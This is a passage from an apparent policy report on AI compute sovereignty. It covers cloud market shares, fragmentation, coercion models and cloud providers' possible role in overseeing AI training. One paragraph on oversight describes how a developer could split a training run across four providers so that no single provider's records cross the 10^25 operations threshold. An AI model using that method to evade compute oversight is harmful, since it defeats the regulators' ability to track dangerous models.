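Such a reserve can't train a leading model, and officials would have to use a weaker one than they are used to. It also has to be built before it is needed. Cruzes (2026) points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that grid connections, substations and cooling take much longer to build than chips take to install. Portugal's government has already had to guarantee up to 260 megavolt-amperes of grid capacity for a gigafactory that the country may not win.

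The main objection on cost is that machines may sit idle, because chips lose much of their value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them. A government can rent the machines out in normal times and take them back in an emergency, but only if the contracts give it that right. The gigafactory terms are weak on this point, because they require a consortium to give priority to exceptionally heavy public workloads only "on a best-efforts basis".

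### Sharing capacity among countries

Countries too small to fill a large site could share one. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that only the United States and China can hope to control everything AI requires, and that other states should pool enough compute so that they can move critical work onto it in a dispute. They accept that the group would still depend on foreign chips. But they claim that a shared fallback makes this dependence reversible, because a country that can keep working during a cutoff can negotiate to regain access instead of accepting whatever terms it is offered.

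The argument for building capacity at home is sound for rented machines. It works less well for the paper's example, the order on Anthropic's models, because a European cluster could not have run Fable without the weights. The fallback would also have needed a different model.

Eighteen EU states have agreed to jointly buy computing time at AI gigafactories, and a state without a site can buy time at one in another country. The Swedish telecoms company Telia plans to bid for a gigafactory with Nokia and three other companies, using linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. A fire or power failure at one site would leave the others running. But a large training job has to run in one place, so EuroHPC JU requires one site in each multi-site project to have the computing capacity of at least 75,000 H100 chips.

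Pooling also gives the host country territorial jurisdiction over the other members' computing. If all the members lost their American providers at once, Finland might give its own hospitals priority over Latvian users on the machines in Oulu. The members can agree on their shares in advance, but that could take time. The gigafactory bidding has already slipped by months while governments arranged their budgets and partners.

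## Whether compute supply is fragmenting, and what that does to government power

Fragmentation means that the world market for compute divides into separate national or regional supplies. This happens when customers increasingly rent from their own country's or bloc's providers, on machines located there and with chips from there. A bank that moves from AWS to Google does not add to fragmentation, because both companies are American.

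The nationality of providers, the location of compute and the supplier of chips can change separately, so it makes sense to measure each one, as Hawkins and colleagues did in their census. When AWS opened its sovereign region in Brandenburg, Europe gained compute on its own territory, but an American company owned it and most of the chips were American designs.

### Market shares

European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed near that level since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue more than tripled from 2017 to 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of it. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each.

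Small changes in these shares mean little, because Synergy revises its figures. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reports an earlier Synergy release that put the European share at 13% and the three American companies' share at 72%. The 15% figure also dates from July 2025, so it can't show any reaction to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

The three companies' combined worldwide share rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it was back at 61%. But other American companies have grown quickly, including the "neoclouds", newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. The table groups Synergy's latest shares by the provider's nationality, using figures from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55%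 in Q3* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

| Nationality | Providers and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, SpaceX 3%, CoreWeave 2%, Anthropic 2%, five others about 1% each | About 77% |
| China | Alibaba 4%, six others about 1% each | About 10% |
| Europe | SAP about 1% | About 1% |
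| Not listed | Smaller providers | About 12% |

Rounding could put the totals off by a few points, since a share listed as "1%" can be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even so, the totals are hard to reconcile with a large shift away from American providers.

Growth rates support the same conclusion. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the world market grew by 55%, AWS by 39%, Microsoft's Azure by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%, although Google's figure includes AI chips it sold to other data centres. OVHcloud, one of the few sizeable European providers, grew by 6% in the quarter to November 2025 and expected 5% to 7% for the year, according to TelecomTV's *Signs of life in Europe’s sovereign cloud sector* (2026).

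The American companies' growth rates are worldwide, however, and the German trade article *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that the AI boom in the United States can hide shifts in Europe. Suppose a provider earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe. If its European revenue falls by 10% while the rest grows by 60%, its total still grows by more than 42%:

(0.75 × 1.6) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 1.425

The boom is weak evidence that no European customers are leaving. The steady 15% share is better evidence, but that figure is more than a year old.

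The cloud market is becoming more concentrated by location. The United States' share of world cloud spending rose in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and the American market grew 49% in the second quarter, against 43% worldwide, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). India, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Ireland also grew faster than average. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026), but that source does not record where the chips are and leaves out those smuggled into China.

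Compute supply is fragmenting most clearly in chips, where Chinese suppliers have taken a large part of their home market from Nvidia. No other country has made a comparable move towards domestic chips. There are also signs of a split between American and Chinese clouds abroad. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud exports, but finds that Chinese providers have gained ground in recent years, especially in East Asia and the Pacific.

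### Claims of rising demand

Companies that sell sovereign services describe a much bigger change. Kyndryl, the American IT company whose takeover of Solvinity the Dutch government blocked, surveyed 3,700 technology leaders in 21 countries. Of these, 65% said they had already changed their cloud strategy because of geopolitical pressure. SiliconANGLE's *Geopolitical pressures and AI initiatives drive enterprise adoption of a sovereign-first cloud* (2026) reports the survey and a Google executive's remark that sovereignty comes up in every customer conversation.

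Both statements could be true without any fragmentation. A company can change its strategy by moving data to another AWS region, buying Google's sovereign product or writing an exit plan, all while keeping an American main provider. Kyndryl launched a range of sovereignty services that same month, so it had a reason to present demand as strong.

In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that world spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $59.3 billion in 2025 to $110.6 billion in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Europe is going all-in on sovereign cloud*. European spending would more than triple to $23.1 billion. But InfoCom's *Οι ευρωπαϊκές δαπάνες για κυρίαρχο cloud θα ξεπεράσουν τις αμερικανικές το 2027* (2026) reports that China accounts for $47.3 billion of the $80.4 billion forecast for 2026. Chinese providers already dominated the Chinese market, so most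 of the world total does not come from customers leaving American companies.

Gartner also predicted that 20% of workloads would shift from global to local providers, by 2027 on SiliconANGLE's account. If European customers moved a fifth of what they spend with the three big American companies, the European providers' share would roughly double:

0.20 × 70% = 14 percentage points

15% + 14% = 29%

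That would return European providers to their 2017 share. The published figures show no sign of a change that large, and OVHcloud would be growing much faster than 6% if one had begun.

InfoCom's account can be read more modestly. Gartner expects 80% of sovereign cloud spending to come from new systems or from old ones not yet moved to any cloud. If the remaining 20% is work that leaves global providers, it would be worth about $4.6 billion in Europe in 2027. Synergy's figures imply a European cloud market of about $87 billion in 2025, so a shift of that size is plausible and would barely change market shares. Local providers could then grow a good deal without American ones losing many existing customers.

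### How a central position becomes power

Customers tend to join the networks that others already use, so a few points in a network end up with far more connections than the rest. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a government with authority over those points can watch what passes through them (the panopticon effect) and shut adversaries out (the chokepoint effect). In cloud computing, the panopticon effect corresponds to compelled access and the chokepoint effect to cutoff.

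Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable institutions at home as well as jurisdiction. The United States has a sanctions office that can list a target overnight and a surveillance law that obliges companies to help. The EU has authority over SWIFT, the bank messaging company, but needs all its members to agree on sanctions, so it can't use its position as freely.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a government can benefit from its position without ordering a cutoff, as long as other governments believe it might.

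The theory fits payment networks better than clouds. A payment system is useless to a bank if no other bank uses it, whereas a company can run its software on a cloud that has few other customers. Size still matters for clouds because a large provider can spread the cost of new services over more customers, and more engineers know how to use its services.

### Why self-protection can leave everyone worse off

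Economists have worked out what happens when other countries see this power coming. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model it in stages. Governments begin by deciding whether to support a home service or restrict the foreign one. A dominant state then threatens to cut off foreign companies unless they make concessions, such as payments or political support. Each company compares the cost of the concession with the cost of losing the service. If V is what the company earns with the service and V₀ what it earns without it, it will accept any demand up to

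V − V₀

The dominant state therefore wants a large gap between the two, and gets it by making its own service attractive and weakening the alternatives. The other government cares about V₀ because that is all its companies keep after the dominant state takes the rest.

In an invented example, each of ten countries can use either a global cloud, run by companies from the dominant state, or a home cloud. The global cloud is worth 100 a year to each country if all ten use it, and 5 less for every country that leaves. A home cloud is worth 60 a year to a country that relies on it fully, but 40 to one that has neglected it.

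1. All ten use the global cloud and neglect their own. A country that lost access would fall from 100 to 40, so the dominant state can demand concessions worth 60 from each, and each keeps 40.
2. A government that expects this can ban the global cloud and build up its own. Its country then gets 60, which is better than 40.
3. All ten do the same. Each gets 60 and the dominant state gets nothing, although each could have had 100 by sharing the global cloud with no demands attached.
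4. The dominant state instead binds itself to take no more than 20% of what the global cloud is worth to each country. Each keeps 80, so all ten stay, and the dominant state collects 20 from each.

| Situation | Each country keeps | Dominant state receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud, no demands | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shared cloud, unlimited demands | 40 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Ten separate clouds | 60 | 0 | 600 |
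| Shared cloud, demands limited to 20% | 80 | 200 | 1,000 |

The dominant state would most like the outcome in the second row, but that outcome can't last once other governments have had time to react. The state does better by limiting its demands, provided that the limit is binding. Otherwise, once the ten countries have let their own clouds decline, it could break its promise and demand 60 again. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way for a powerful state to make such promises credible. Chavez's proposal for binding American rules on cutoffs follows the same logic.

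Even a limited demand may drive countries away if enough others have already left for other reasons. After six departures, the global cloud is worth 70 to each of the remaining four. They keep 56 after the 20% demand, less than the 60 they could get at home, so they leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The complete break-up is an extreme result of the simplest model. In the general version, countries move away from the dominant state but don't necessarily cut every tie. The model also has only one dominant state, while a country that leaves American clouds may be tempted by Chinese ones. It also assumes that governments can steer their companies' choices, but most have so far steered only public purchasing.

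A June 2026 follow-up by Clayton and colleagues helps explain why the pressure falls on companies rather than governments. They point out that complying with a demand may do a company little harm and still be worth a lot to the state that makes it. For Telekom Deutschland, losing Bank Melli Iran as a customer mattered little compared with protecting its parent's American business.

### Whether customers have anywhere to go

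Some people think the United States can use this power with little harm to itself because its customers have no good alternative. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, says American providers invest about €10 billion a quarter in Europe, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any serious challenger. Market shares support him so far. European providers kept losing share after Adobe's 2019 cutoff in Venezuela, and they had regained none of it by 2025, three years after Amsterdam Trade Bank lost its suppliers. Most central banks also hardly reacted when other countries' reserves were frozen.

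Clayton and colleagues answer a similar argument about the dollar, that small rivals don't threaten American financial power. They find that power depends on the share a state controls, but not in proportion. If a state controls a share s of a country's foreign supply and withholds it, the effective price of that supply rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (e − 1))

where e measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. The paper uses 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for goods and other services.

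| Share controlled | Price rise, financial services | Price rise, goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |

In finance, a fall in the dominant state's market share from 90% to 80% removes more than half of the price effect. A rival that gains those 10 points does not acquire the power that the dominant state loses, because buyers can easily do without a supplier that has a tenth of the market. The paper concludes that countries can gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical supplies, with little fragmentation of trade as a whole.

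This is encouraging for cloud customers, but the paper gives no separate estimate for cloud computing. Its calculation also assumes that only one company loses access. A European provider with 2% of the market can host a single refiner or court, but it could not absorb every European AWS customer in the same month. A small alternative therefore protects far better against a sanctions listing than against a cutoff of a whole country.

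Customers who have no alternative to American providers this year may have one in ten years. The first signs that using this power drives customers away are therefore likely to be decisions about new systems, such as Switzerland's choice not to use AWS for its electronic identity, and rules such as the EU's proposed assurance levels. These decisions would show up in revenue figures only years later. So far there is little evidence that American orders have reduced American providers' sales, and no better evidence that they never will.

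A middle course is to keep foreign providers but make them easier to replace. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this "managed interdependence" and recommends that countries map their dependencies, diversify suppliers and require systems that work together. Some governments hope to go further, with a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that is neither American nor Chinese. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote with the Carnegie Endowment after a June workshop, considers this viable only if a coalition of countries agrees on standards and pools its purchasing. It warns that the US government might break up such a coalition by offering its members separate deals.

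### Cloud providers as overseers of AI

Governments also want power over cloud providers for a different purpose, the supervision of advanced AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and many developers rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that the companies renting them out should help to enforce AI rules, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks report suspicious payments. They describe four roles:

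- **Security:** protecting models from theft and sabotage.
- **Record keeping:** noting who uses how much compute.
- **Verification:** checking customers' identities and some of what they report about their work.
- **Enforcement:** refusing or withdrawing compute when a customer breaks the rules.

Providers already hold much of the information they would need, because they bill for it. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice because it often waits for data. The job then uses

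10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a cloud provider could tell from its own records that a customer had probably exceeded that threshold. Patterns in chip activity can also help the provider distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model.

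A customer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among four providers, each of which would see less than 10²⁵ operations. Training across several sites is harder, but if it worked, a scheme that relied on each provider's separate records would miss the run. Providers also can't currently check what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code and data.

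In January 2025, President Trump revoked the proposal's main American basis, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Heim and colleagues had built their case study on the order, which was to have made providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The export rule of November 2026 brings back some checks on customers, but it aims to keep compute from companies in embargoed countries, not to find dangerous models.

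Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight could cause fragmentation. If only one country imposes it, developers may move their work to places with weaker rules, and foreign public bodies may become less willing to buy from that country's providers. A provider also uses the same control plane to stop a dangerous training run as to lock out a sanctioned prosecutor, so a foreign government that accepts this kind of enforcement has to trust Washington not to misuse it for cutoffs.

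### What governments would lose and gain

Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a useful complement to export controls, because the US government can use them to regulate chips that have already left the country. If a customer moves from AWS to the French provider Scaleway, the US government can no longer order the provider to report or stop a training run, and has to ask the French government instead. It still controls the supply of new chips.

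The total loss would be modest unless the shift were very large. By the rough calculation given earlier, the United States can claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute, including 48% of the investment outside its borders. If American companies lost a quarter of that foreign share, the total would be

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.36) ≈ 0.71

Even if they lost all of it, the 54% on American soil would remain. The tool would weaken most for compute in countries that don't cooperate with the US government, where it is hardest to replace.

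France and the EU would gain the authority the United States lost. They could require Scaleway to keep records under European law, and they would face less risk that a foreign government would read or stop their own work. Overall oversight of AI might improve if the EU used this authority more actively than the United States does. It would get worse if the customer moved to a country with no AI rules, or if American and European authorities stopped sharing information.

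Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, which is some evidence that developers will move work to avoid rules. But they did so to get chips, not to escape safety rules. Evidence on whether developers would move to escape safety rules is scarce, partly because few governments have yet given providers duties strict enough to be worth escaping.

Oversight through cloud providers is more promising for training models than for running them. The largest training runs still need huge clusters, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But a single server with eight H100s can run a large open-weight model, and anyone who owns such a server can do this without a cloud provider. A government could therefore keep good track of who trains the most capable models but not of who runs them.

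Safety has played little part in the debate over sovereignty so far. According to the Stanford and Carnegie memo, governments outside the United States and China worry mainly about dependence, and saw the June order more as proof of an American "kill switch" than as a warning about dangerous models. The memo suggests this could change if capable models spread and cause serious harm across borders.

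The memo also discusses a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. Many governments don't trust American guarantees, which makes the bargain hard to strike. According to the memo, it is most feasible with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what other countries could offer.
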